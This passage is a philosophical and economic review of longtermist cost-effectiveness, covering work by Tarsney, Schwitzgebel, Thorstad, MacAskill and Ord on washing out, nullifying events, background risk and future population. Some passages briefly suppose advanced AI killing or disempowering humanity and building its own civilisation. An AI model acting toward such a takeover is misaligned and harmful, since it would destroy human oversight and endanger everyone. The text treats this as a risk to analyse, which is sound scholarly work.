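The philosopher Price defends the use of rough estimates in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that people cannot wait for better numbers, because doing nothing is also a choice. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers at the agency put the risk at around 1 in 100. Neither group had a large sample of launches. Shuttles were lost on two of the programme's 135 missions,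 so the engineers' rough estimate was far closer. Price adds that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, so those who would dismiss a danger to the whole species carry the heavier burden of proof.

Price is right that a decision-maker has to take some view of the probability, even if it is a range. But his *Challenger* example makes expert judgement look more reliable than it is for AI risk. The engineers knew the rocket's parts and had seen them under stress, whereas nobody has seen an AI system come close to ending humanity. His principle also does not help us choose between the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent and the experts' 3 per cent.

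That choice may matter less than it seems for the calculation in the previous section. Greaves and MacAskill assumed a 0.1 per cent risk from AI, which is below both medians. On their most cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, AI work would be as cost-effective as bednets even if the risk were only 1 in 4 million, provided that $1 billion removed 1 per cent of that risk. Bednets would be more cost-effective if the risk were 1 in 30 million, the figure college graduates gave in the odds format, but no group of specialists gave a median anywhere near that low.

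The calculation also needs the share of the risk that the money would remove, which a forecast of catastrophe does not provide. Another comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an incoming asteroid that everyone expects a space agency to deflect. Forecasters would put the chance of disaster near zero, yet cancelling the mission would be a terrible mistake. A low forecast can mean that the danger is slight or that people will probably deal with it. These two possibilities are especially hard to separate with AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them, and nobody knows what the risk would be if they stopped. Ord's estimates also allow for the efforts he expects people to make. When the tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest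 share. Their answers show where they thought money would help most, but not how much of the risk it would remove.

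## Whether a difference made now would last

If a donation averts a catastrophe but a different disaster kills everyone fifty years later, the donation has added only fifty years to human history. The factor q in the calculation, the chance that a difference lasts, accounts for this problem. Philosophers call it washing out, meaning that an action's expected effect shrinks as one looks further ahead, perhaps so quickly that the far future hardly matters to the choice.

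An effect can fade because later events destroy it or would have brought it about anyway. It can also stay large while people have no idea whether it will be good or bad, so its possible gains and losses cancel out in expected value. Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, uses "washing out" only for the second case. His example is a driver who might crash into the future founder of a world government or into her chief opponent.

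Making a lasting difference is easy if it doesn't have to be important. For example, a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground will probably still be there in a million years. Finding a difference that is both lasting and important is harder, and preventing extinction looks like the best candidate.

### A million dollars spent two ways

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2023) models the worry about fading in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. He accepts longtermists' ethics and their use of expected value, but mostly picks numbers unfavourable to them. If their case still survives in this model, fading alone does not defeat it.

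Suppose a donor can spend $1 million either on public health in poor countries or on reducing existential risk, for example through research on new pathogens. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000, so spending the $1 million on them would save about 333 lives. Tarsney counts each life saved as 30 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in good health, for a total of about 10,000 QALYs.

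To find out what the second option achieves, Tarsney asks how much humanity could do if it tried as hard as possible. Five billion people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year supply 10¹³ hours of labour a year, or 10¹⁶ hours over a thousand years. He supposes that all this labour, devoted to nothing but survival, would raise the chance of surviving the thousand years by at least one percentage point. A million dollars hires about ten people for a year, or 20,000 hours:

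p = (20,000 ÷ 10¹⁶) × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴

This p is the Δp of the earlier calculation, now defined as the change in the probability that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now. Tarsney thinks the number is far too low, because early efforts usually achieve more than later ones. Another estimate he cites implies 10⁻⁷ for the same money, five million times higher.

The far future begins after those thousand years. From then on, what Tarsney calls exogenous nullifying events could erase the difference that the donation made. A war or a pathogen might destroy the civilisation that the donation helped to save. Or, in the world where humanity died out, another intelligent species might evolve or arrive from elsewhere and take its place. In both cases, whether humanity survived those thousand years no longer affects what exists. The expected number of these events per year is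 r. If r is constant, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), the formula that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used for humanity's survival so far.

The expected value of the donation is then

EV = p × ∫₀ᵀ [vₑ + vₛ × n(s(t − tₗ))] × e^(−rt) dt

| Symbol | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Rise in the chance that a civilisation exists when the far future begins | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
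| t | Years since the far future began | runs from 0 to T |
| T | Time when the last stars burn out | 10¹⁴ years |
| vₑ | Value of civilisation on Earth | 6 billion QALYs a year |
| vₛ | Value of civilisation around each settled star | 300 million QALYs a year |
| n(x) | Number of stars within x light years of Earth | from astronomical estimates |
| s | Speed at which settlement spreads | one tenth of the speed of light |
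| tₗ | Time when settlement of other stars begins | 0 |
| r | Nullifying events per year | left open |

The term in square brackets is the value of having a civilisation at time t, and e^(−rt) is the chance that the donation still affects whether one exists then. The integral sums their product over all future years.

### If humanity stays on Earth

Without space settlement, the term for other stars disappears and T falls to 500 million years, roughly the earliest date at which a brightening Sun might make Earth uninhabitable. For all but the smallest values of r, the integral of e^(−rt) is then close to 1/r, which is the average wait for the first nullifying event. The donation beats public health if

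(2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹) ÷ r > 10,000

The product in brackets is 0.00012 QALYs a year. To reach 10,000 QALYs at that pace, the difference has to last about 83 million years, so r must be below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or roughly one nullifying event in 83 million years.

That condition is very demanding. Even the survival record's lowest upper limit on natural extinction risk, 1 in 870,000 a year, is about a hundred times higher than the threshold. Tarsney thinks the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth could exceed the threshold by itself. Even with no nullifying events, the donation would yield only 60,000 QALYs over 500 million years of civilisation, six times the result for public health.

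A more hopeful p makes the condition much easier to satisfy. For AI safety, Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound of 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion implies a p of 10⁻⁸ for $1 million, if the effect is proportional to the money. The difference then has to last only about 170 years into the far future, and any r below 0.006 a year is enough. Tarsney reaches the same threshold by assuming a p of 10⁻¹⁰ and a Solar System that supports a hundred times as much value as today. An r of 0.006 would mean a 45 per cent chance of a nullifying event each century, so even a fairly dangerous future would satisfy the condition.

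### If humanity settles other stars

With space settlement and the original, very low p, the threshold for r rises to about 0.000135 a year, more than ten thousand times the Earth-bound figure. Settlers moving outwards in every direction at a constant speed fill a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of its radius. On Tarsney's numbers, they would have reached about 90 stars after a thousand years, 92,000 after ten thousand and 92 million after a hundred thousand.

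The threshold can be worked out by hand. While the settlers are still inside the Milky Way, the number of stars they have reached after t years is about 9.2 × 10⁻⁸ × t³. The integral of t³ × e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴, so the expected value is roughly

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 3 × 10⁸ × 9.2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6/r⁴ = 3.3 × 10⁻¹² ÷ r⁴

This equals 10,000 QALYs when r is 0.000135, of which Earth contributes less than one. r matters so much because it is raised to the fourth power. On Earth, a difference that lasts ten times as long is worth ten times as much. With cubic growth, it is worth ten thousand times as much, because it also reaches a time when a thousand times as many stars have people.

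| Nullifying events per year (r) | Average wait for the first | Value of $1 million, Earth only (QALYs) | Value of $1 million, with space settlement (QALYs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 years | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 years | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 years | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 years | 12 | 330 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million years | 120 | 470 billion |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 million years | 12,000 | 4.5 quadrillion |

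Public health achieves 10,000 QALYs in every row. The last column grows more slowly below 10⁻⁵ because the settlers reach the edge of the galaxy after 1.3 million years and stars become much scarcer.

Current forecasts of extinction fall on both sides of the threshold. The superforecasters' median of 1 per cent by 2100 is about 0.00013 a year. If that risk continued for ever, the two uses of the money would be almost equally good. The domain experts' 6 per cent is about 0.0008 a year, and at that rate the donation would be worth less than 10 QALYs. But both groups were forecasting the risk up to 2100, not the risk thousands of years from now. Tarsney is fairly confident that r is below 0.01 and sees no clear reason to rule out values as low as 10⁻²⁰.

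Tarsney keeps the rate r constant partly for simplicity. The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thornley points out that a constant r is compatible with this hypothesis, because it applies only after the first thousand years. Tarsney is wary of assuming a further decline after that. Settling other stars would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but much less against engineered pathogens or hostile AI. Most of the dangers that now worry people were also unimaginable a century ago, so new technology may keep adding to the list. Thorstad argues against the time of perils hypothesis itself.

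### The first thousand years

Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry, in a 2022 critique of an earlier draft, object that in the model nothing can nullify the donation's effect for the first thousand years. A sceptic about persistence would not grant that. Tarsney's p does cover this period, since it is the probability that civilisation still exists at the end of it, but he estimates p by supposing what all of humanity could achieve and scaling that down, without considering what might go wrong in, say, the 2300s.

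One way to fill the gap is to multiply a cut in this century's risk by the chance of surviving the rest of the thousand years. If Ord's 1 in 6 risk applied to every century, that chance would be about a fifth. Multiplying p by a fifth matters little because plausible values of p already differ by a factor of millions.

The loss looks far greater if the test is whether we can still trace an effect. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic study, assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes so much that historical trends no longer apply. At that rate, the chance that they still apply after a thousand years is about 1 in 600 million. This discount is sensible for a policy whose value we infer from past trends, but too steep for the benefits of survival. If people are alive in a thousand years because somebody prevented a pandemic, they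 are alive whether or not today's trends still hold, and the donor needs to know only that their lives will on average be good.

Friedman and colleagues also question whether the argument needs the far future, since preventing extinction in the next few decades would save people who are now alive. Seven billion people with an average of 40 years left would lose 280 billion life years (the critique gives 28 billion, an arithmetic error). With Tarsney's p, $1 million saves less than a hundredth of an expected QALY. With a p of 10⁻⁷, it saves 28,000, nearly three times what public health achieves, without counting future generations. Donors who accept the higher p can therefore ignore washing out.

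### A chain a billion years long

In Tarsney's model, the effects of a donation can last as long as there are stars. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that we should give no weight to effects a billion or more years away. One reason he gives is that we cannot tell which actions would help. In his negligibility argument, he claims that even if we could tell, the expected benefit would still be close to zero.

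Suppose someone gives $100,000 in the hope that a trillion more happy people will exist a billion years from now. The gift can make that difference only if a chain of events connects it to those people. Each event in the chain must depend on the gift, and the trillion people's existence must depend on each event. The chain breaks if something later undoes the gift's effect or would have produced the same result anyway. If the chain has a 50 per cent chance of breaking each century, the chance that it holds for ten million centuries is less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

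Schwitzgebel then makes much more favourable assumptions. He grants a 1 per cent chance that, if humanity gets through the next 10,000 years, it will nearly eliminate existential risk and secure good values permanently. After that, the chance of a break is only 1 per cent per million years. A billion years contains a thousand such periods, and 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.00004. Combined with the initial 1 per cent, this reduces whatever small chance the gift had of mattering by seven orders of magnitude. He compares this with voting in an election with ten million voters, where one vote has perhaps a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the result. He thinks our confidence in deciding the fate of a trillion people after a billion years should be lower by far more than a few orders of magnitude.

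The kinder version does not support Schwitzgebel's conclusion, because even a 0.004 per cent chance has a large expected value when multiplied by the stakes. A 1 per cent chance of a break per million years equals Tarsney's r of 10⁻⁸. At that rate, 99 per cent of the value in Tarsney's model of space settlement arrives within the first billion years. The remaining 1 per cent still comes to about 45 trillion QALYs, or 450 billion after multiplying by Schwitzgebel's initial 1 per cent. The model overstates the number of stars at such distances and ignores the expansion of the universe, but those errors would have to be enormous to bring the result down to 10,000.

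The benefit becomes negligible only if breaks are more common. Schwitzgebel prefers to assume that the effect lasts only if a thousand one-in-ten events all occur, about one every million years, which gives a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. No plausible number of future people can offset so small a chance. Even then, on Tarsney's model, the first few million years would be worth tens of billions of QALYs. The two philosophers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Schwitzgebel's argument concerns the future after the first billion years, and he supports efforts to reduce existential risk because of their likely effects over the next thousand years. Tarsney thinks there is some reason to be longtermists "on the scale of thousands or millions" of years. At an r of 10⁻⁵, nearly all of the donation's value arrives within the first one or two million years.

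### Why extinction may be different

Schwitzgebel assumes that the difference is equally likely to disappear in each new period. Extinction does not fit this assumption well, because humanity cannot recover from it. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), a paper on risk policy, describes ruin as an absorbing barrier, a state that a system can enter but never leave. If people would have died out without the donation, no later generation would have existed to make it redundant. Somebody else might have solved the problem anyway, but only before the catastrophe, and p should already include that possibility.

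However, preventing extinction makes a difference only for as long as humanity then survives. Every later century brings its own dangers, and a donation that prevents extinction in 2050 has no further benefit after an extinction in 5050. The irreversibility of extinction therefore rules out one kind of break in Schwitzgebel's chain but does not reduce the risk of later catastrophe. Nor does it support the 2014 paper's claim that the harm of total ruin is effectively infinite, because if humanity will eventually die out anyway, dying out earlier means losing a finite number of years.

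If humans went extinct, another civilisation might eventually replace ours. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill estimates that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there would be a more than even chance of another species building a civilisation while Earth is still habitable. If none did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If these civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth, say, 75 per cent less than it first appears.

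The possibility of replacement by another species matters more the later most of the value arrives. If r is close to the space-settlement threshold, 99 per cent of the value arrives within about 75,000 years, which is probably too soon for another species to have taken our place. Replacement is a much more serious problem in the Earth-bound case, where the difference has to last 83 million years.

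If AI killed or disempowered humanity, a replacement civilisation might arise at once. MacAskill points out that such an AI would probably go on to build a civilisation of its own. Tarsney's model considers only whether an intelligent civilisation exists, so in that model preventing an AI takeover could change almost nothing. Donors who fund AI safety for the sake of the far future therefore have to believe that a civilisation run by AI would be worse than one run by people.

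### The historical evidence and the case for lock-in

History offers some evidence on how long the effects of large events last. Thorstad draws on persistence studies, in which economists and other social scientists look for the effects of long-past events in present-day data. American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, yet half a century later researchers found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

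Researchers have also reported lasting effects. The African slave trade may still be lowering trust and incomes in the worst-hit regions, and the introduction of the plough may have shaped the division of labour between men and women. Thorstad replies that such findings are rare and often disputed. Most of these events also did at least as much good or harm at the time as they did later, so they do not show that an action's distant effects commonly outweigh its immediate ones.

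He concludes that for most actions, the probability of a long-run effect falls faster than its size grows, a pattern he calls rapid diminution. For example, if an action's long-run effects followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of saving more than fifty would be under one in a million, and the chance of saving billions would add nothing noticeable to the average.

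This evidence tells us less about extinction than about other changes. Hiroshima recovered because people elsewhere in Japan survived to rebuild it and move there, and extinction would leave nobody to do so. Thorstad accepts that NASA's asteroid survey may be an exception to his rule. In a talk, he explained that nearly all of its expected long-run effect comes from early warning of an impact, which is much more likely to help than to harm. He estimates that the $70 million survey costs $7 per life, but he apparently left out the chance of an impact. With 10¹³ future lives, a 1-in-6,000 chance of a large impact per century and a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected one causes extinction, the survey costs about $42,000 per life. Bednets are a better buy at that price, so the survey is an exception only if the future holds more lives than his most cautious estimate.

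Historical evidence gives more reason to doubt that improvements to institutions or values would last. Tarsney suspects that r is higher for these, because later generations can reverse a reform or adopt it themselves if we fail to. MacAskill disagrees, arguing that history has been changeable largely because rulers die, cannot choose their successors' values, and face rivals and surprises. He thinks advanced AI could remove all of these obstacles to lasting control. A dominant government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, store copies of the AI in many places, and reload the original to check whether later versions had drifted from their purpose. Leaders might also live indefinitely or design citizens who agree with them.

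A regime would not need all of this from the start. If it could use ten years in power to secure the next twenty, and those to secure the next forty, a brief advantage might become permanent. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He expects about a third of the variance in how good the future will be to disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

He makes a good case that past instability does not prove future instability, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before it settles. But no government has yet built the machinery he describes, and his argument requires it to work without serious failure for far longer than any institution has lasted. Schwitzgebel suggests that a world order too rigid to change might raise existential risk, because it could not respond to problems its founders failed to foresee. If so, the rigidity that keeps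 a regime stable could also shorten the life of the civilisation it governs.

### When nobody knows the rate

Neither history nor theory establishes the value of r, and Tarsney does not settle on one. Putting an average of the plausible rates into the formula gives the wrong answer, because the duration of a difference does not vary in proportion to the rate.

Suppose you are 99 per cent confident that r is 10⁻³ a year, so that a difference lasts 1,000 years on average, and give the remaining 1 per cent to an r of 10⁻⁶, at which it lasts a million. The expected duration is

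0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990 years

10,000 of these roughly 11,000 years come from the possibility you consider very unlikely. The average of the two rates is about 0.00099, which would imply a duration of only 1,010 years.

The same example shows why it is wrong to assume a constant risk when the rate is unknown. If 10,000 years passed without a nullifying event, your confidence in the lower rate should rise from 1 per cent to more than 99 per cent, because the higher rate gives only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of going that long without one. The risk you expect per year therefore falls over time even if the true rate never changes. This also applies to Schwitzgebel's chain. Someone who is nearly sure that it has a 50 per cent chance of breaking each century, but gives a 1 per cent credence to his lower figure of 1 per cent per million years, should put the chance that it lasts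 a billion years at about 1 in 2 million, which is vastly larger than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Uncertainty about r can therefore greatly increase the weight of the far future in an expected value calculation. On Earth alone, 11,000 years are still worth only 1.3 QALYs at Tarsney's p. With space settlement, the 1 per cent credence contributes about 4.7 billion QALYs, and the other 99 per cent contributes about 3 QALYs. Tarsney gets even larger numbers by also giving small credences to faster settlement and far larger populations.

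Whether uncertainty about r helps the longtermist depends on the starting point. It raises the expected duration for someone who was sure that r was 10⁻³. But if someone sure of 10⁻⁶ adopted the same credences, 99% in 10⁻³ and 1% in 10⁻⁶, their expected duration would fall from a million years to about 11,000. The result depends on how much credence the lowest rates deserve, and there is no record of other civilisations from which to estimate this.

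## How continuing risk and population change the value of survival

Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (*Ethics*, 2024), a critique of published estimates, also focuses mainly on whether the yearly risk will ever be very low. Thorstad argues that longtermists overvalue survival for three reasons. They quote risks over all time, although people today can mostly affect only nearby centuries. They leave out the other dangers humanity would still face. They also assume that population will stay near the most that Earth or space can support. He accepts for the sake of argument that adding happy lives is good, and he considers only extinction.

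### Risk per century and risk over all time

Cumulative risk covers many periods, whereas period risk is the chance of a catastrophe within one of them, such as a century. If the risk is r in each of N centuries, humanity survives them all with probability (1 − r)^N, so the cumulative risk is

1 − (1 − r)^N

At 1 per cent a century, for example, the cumulative risk over a hundred centuries is 63 per cent.

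Bostrom's cut of 10⁻⁸ applies to the cumulative risk over a billion years, or ten million centuries. After such a cut, humanity must have at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long:

(1 − r)^10,000,000 ≥ 10⁻⁸

This requires r to be at most about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, or roughly two in a million per century (the working paper gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁶). Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for the coming century is about 90,000 times higher. If risk is constant, Bostrom's apparently tiny change therefore requires the risk per century to fall enormously and stay that low for ten million centuries.

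Toby Ord disputes this in comments on a forum post of Thorstad's paper. He says there only has to be some chance, say one in a million, that risk will fall that far for other reasons, so the action itself does not have to cause the fall. Very low extinction rates do occur in nature, since the nautilus has survived for about 500 million years.

Ord is right that one action need not make every later century safe, but the value of reducing risk this century still depends on humanity's chance of surviving later ones. Suppose that humanity, once through this century, has a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a billion years. Raising the overall chance of lasting that long by 10⁻⁸ would require cutting this century's risk by one percentage point. Ord thinks the chance of lasting safety is much higher. If it were 10 per cent, cutting this century's risk by one in ten million would be enough.

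### The biosecurity estimate, reworked

Thorstad's main worked example comes from Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. They consider a $250 billion programme that would bring health systems everywhere up to international standards and keep them there for a century. They assume it would reduce the risk of extinction from biological catastrophes by 1 per cent of whatever that risk is. The cut is so small because anyone designing a pathogen to kill everybody would probably design it to defeat medical defences. About 10¹⁶ years of life are at stake, which is roughly ten billion people for a million years. If b is the biological risk per century, the cost per life year is

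$250 billion ÷ (b × 0.01 × 10¹⁶)

The highest value used for b is 2 per cent, the median answer in an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. At that value, saving a year of life costs $0.125.

The calculation leaves out every other danger. Thorstad adds a total risk of r per century, which includes b. A century of ten billion people contains 10¹² life years, so the expected number of future life years is

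10¹² × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + ...] ≈ 10¹² × (1/r − 1)

At an r of 20 per cent, humanity can expect four more centuries instead of ten thousand. If the programme lowers total risk from r to r − 0.01b in every century, it adds

10¹² × [1/(r − 0.01b) − 1/r] = 10¹² × 0.01b ÷ [r(r − 0.01b)]

That is about five billion life years, at $50 each.

Thorstad then limits the cut to the present century. The programme raises the chance of getting through this century by 0.01b, and getting through it is worth 1/r centuries on average: this one, plus the 1/r − 1 expected after it. The gain is therefore

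10¹² × 0.01b ÷ r

This comes to one billion life years, at $250 each. This estimate is fairer than the $50 one, because Millett and Snyder-Beattie priced only one century of protection, and the $50 figure leaves out the cost of protection in all later centuries.

They also estimated b in two other ways. One starts from the chance that research on dangerous pathogens causes a pandemic and assumes that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe. The other extends the pattern of deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks to events that kill more than five billion people.

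| Basis for the biological risk | Risk per century | Original cost per life year | With 20% total risk, cut in every century | With 20% total risk, cut in this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $2,000 | $250 to $10,000 |
| Pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $62,500 to $3.1 million |
| Past wars and attacks | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 |

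Thorstad's table gives $200 and $1,000 as the upper costs in the survey row because it starts from 0.5 per cent rather than the 0.05 per cent in the original.

He estimates that the best global health charities provide a year of life for about $100. Every figure in the last column is worse than that, but many are still acceptable by the standards of health services in rich countries, which often pay up to $100,000 for a healthy year of life.

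Millett and Snyder-Beattie also estimate the risk and the length of the future separately and then multiply them, even though dangerous worlds tend to have short futures. Thorstad mentions this further flaw only in a footnote, but it can be just as serious. Suppose there is an even chance that biological risk is 4 per cent a century for ever, so that humanity lasts 25 centuries on average, or that it is zero and humanity lasts 10,000 centuries. The average risk is 2 per cent and the average future is about 5,000 centuries, which multiply to 100 centuries at stake. But the risk exists only in the world with the short future, so the correct figure is 0.5 × 4 per cent × 25, or half a century. Ord wrote that this point intrigued him much more than the correction for background risk did.

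Ord questions the premise that a high background risk would persist. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed humanity would last as long as a typical mammal species, which Ord finds less contentious than assuming endless danger. Even a 1-in-400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would by itself give humanity an expected future of more than a million years. He agrees that if risk does stay high, the benefit of reducing it falls from overwhelming to "just 'large'".

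In Greaves and MacAskill's AI estimate, $1 billion of spending reduces existential risk by 1 in 100,000. If 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, that saves lives for $1 each in expectation. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, the expected future shrinks to five centuries with ten billion lives in each, and the same money saves 500,000 lives at $2,000 each. AI work is then only twice as cost-effective as bednets, rather than four thousand times, and a small error in the 1 in 100,000 estimate could reverse that lead.

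### Why a more dangerous world can make survival worth less

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) shows that higher estimates of existential risk often weaken the case for reducing it, though many people assume they strengthen it. If each century of human existence has the value v and carries the same risk r, surviving the present century is worth v/r. Removing one percentage point of this century's risk is then worth 0.01 × v/r, which is half a century's value if r is 2 per cent but only a twentieth if r is 20 per cent.

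It may be easier to remove a percentage point from a large risk than from a small one. So suppose that the action removes a fixed fraction f of the risk. The probability it removes is f × r, and the gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of reducing risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20 per cent risk is worth the same as halving a 2 per cent risk, and eliminating this century's risk is worth one extra century.

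More generous assumptions do not help much while r stays at 20 per cent. A 10 per cent cut that applied to every future century would be worth five ninths of a century. If the value of a century grew with the square of the time elapsed, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk would be worth 4.5 times the value of the present century. With the same growth and a risk of 0.2 per cent, the same cut would be worth about 50,000 times that value. Fast growth makes a long future more valuable, so a persistent danger also takes away more value. Ord made broadly the same point about high risk in *The Precipice*.

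The time of perils hypothesis changes this result because it separates the risk now from the risk later. Suppose the danger lasts N centuries at risk r and then falls to a much lower level rₗ. The safe future is worth S = v × (1 − rₗ)/rₗ when it begins, and removing a fraction f of this century's risk gains

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S

The first part can never exceed v, so the total depends almost entirely on the second part, which is large only if the danger ends soon and later risk is very low. If r is 20 per cent, cutting the risk this century by 10 per cent is worth the following number of present centuries.

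| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares the short and long versions to two people who each face a 20 per cent daily chance of dying, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving until Monday. The second will almost certainly die before the year ends, whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

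If the period of danger is short, a high present risk strengthens the case again. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1 per cent, a 10 per cent cut in the present risk is worth 16 centuries when that risk is 20 per cent, but only about two when it is 2 per cent. The same proportional cut removes more danger when the risk is higher, and the future it protects is just as long.

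The biosecurity programme's cost per life year changes in the same way. In the most favourable case, it falls from $250 to about $1.60 if the danger lasts two centuries and risk then drops to 0.1 per cent. The cost is about $9 if the danger lasts ten centuries, $65 if it lasts twenty, and nearly $250 again if it lasts fifty. Someone who accepts the 2 per cent estimate of biological risk therefore mainly has to judge how long the danger will last.

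### Whether the danger will pass

People who believe risk is high now usually blame new technology. Later technology will be even more powerful, so they need a reason to expect risk to fall rather than rise. Thorstad examines three reasons other writers have offered.

Space settlement is the most familiar way the time of perils might end. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who gave that period its name, thought that surviving civilisations would have to spread to other worlds. Thorstad shares Tarsney's worry that settling other planets would protect people mainly against natural disasters, which Ord considers a tiny part of the total risk. He thinks an AI able to control all life on Earth would probably be able to deal with a Martian colony too, and that people who released a lethal pathogen could probably also send it to Mars. The distances between stars might protect a civilisation spread across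 many of them, but people will not have settled that widely for many millennia, and a safe period that starts so late is worth little, as the table shows.

Better institutions might also reduce the risk. Sagan feared that humanity was gaining power faster than wisdom, and Ord hopes that it will become more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad questions whether the effect would be large enough. A government that cared only about its own citizens, and had 5 per cent of the world's people, would have twenty times as many to protect if it governed everyone. For China or India, with more than 15 per cent each, the number would rise less than sevenfold. Thorstad thinks the risk has to fall by a far larger factor than that. Governments can appoint commissioners for future generations, but voters may reject a system that is much more patient than they are.

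The institutions would also have to last. If one century carried a 10 per cent risk, about a hundred thousand later centuries would have to carry none to bring the average risk per century down to one in a million. Each generation can gain by taking risks that would mostly harm its successors, who cannot punish it. Ord calls this part of Thorstad's paper very good and suggests a constitution for humanity that gives each generation a shrinking share of a fixed risk budget. If the risk were 10 per cent in one century and halved every century after that, the total could never exceed 20 per cent. Somebody would still have to enforce the budget.

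The argument Thorstad takes most seriously is an economic argument for safer technology from a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. A society that divides its workers and researchers sensibly between consumption and safety will therefore put a growing share into safety. Under certain conditions, risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

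In Aschenbrenner's model, however, the danger comes from the amount people consume. That assumption fits climate change better than engineered pandemics or AI, where the danger comes from the technology itself. Safety research can also create risk, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. And the result depends on societies spending the right amount on safety. Thorstad expects them to spend too little, because every country would rather leave the cost of global safety to others.

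These objections show that nobody has established the hypothesis, but they don't show that it is improbable. Thorstad also sets aside the idea his critics rely on most, that advanced AI might end the danger by giving one entity the power to manage all the other risks, because he considers it too large a subject for the paper.

The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* disputes the premise that the risk is constant. Nuclear war threatens people for as long as the weapons exist, but the arrival of superintelligent AI may be a danger that humanity has to survive only once. It may also be impossible to build such a system. In either case, later centuries would not face the risk. The post gives a 5 or 10 per cent probability to some development that secures humanity's long-run survival. When a reader asked why the figure was not 0.5 per cent or 50 per cent, the author answered that it was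 a subjective judgement.

The distinction between one-off and recurring dangers is important, but the end of one large danger would not be enough to make the future long. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI. If the AI risk disappeared after this century and the rest continued, humanity would still face a risk of nearly 7 per cent a century and could expect to last about fifteen more centuries. To last much longer, the other large risks would also have to be temporary, or a well-behaved AI would have to control them.

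### How many people there will be

Thorstad's third correction applies to V even if humanity lasts. MacAskill illustrates the future in *What We Owe the Future* with stick figures that each stand for ten billion people. If ten billion people live on Earth at a time for 500 million years, he would need five million figures. Geruso and Spears (2023) put the number at two or three in *With a Whimper*.

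Two economists use the United Nations' central population projection up to 2100, then assume that every country settles at a low birth rate that is already common. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself. At 1.66, the American rate in 2020, births would fall from about 140 million a year to 20 million by around 2350, and fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion born so far.

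The exact fertility rate makes little difference to the total number of future births. At 1.8 children per woman, births fall below ten million a year in 2660, and at 1.0 they fall below it in 2270. Either way, roughly 20 to 40 billion births are still to come, and the range narrows to 20 to 30 billion at rates of 1.66 or below.

Geruso and Spears found 27 countries with good records in which the lifetime average number of children per woman had fallen below 1.9 for some group born since 1950. The average had not risen back above two in any of them. Groups with large families could in theory become the majority, but their birth rates are falling too, and many of their children adopt the habits of the current majority.

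If only 30 billion people are still to be born, preventing extinction is worth far less than in any of Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios. With that population and their other inputs, NASA's early asteroid survey would save about ten future lives for its $71 million. AI work would cost around $3,300 per future life saved, close to the cost of saving a life with bednets. Thorstad concludes that raising the future population could then matter more than protecting it from extinction.

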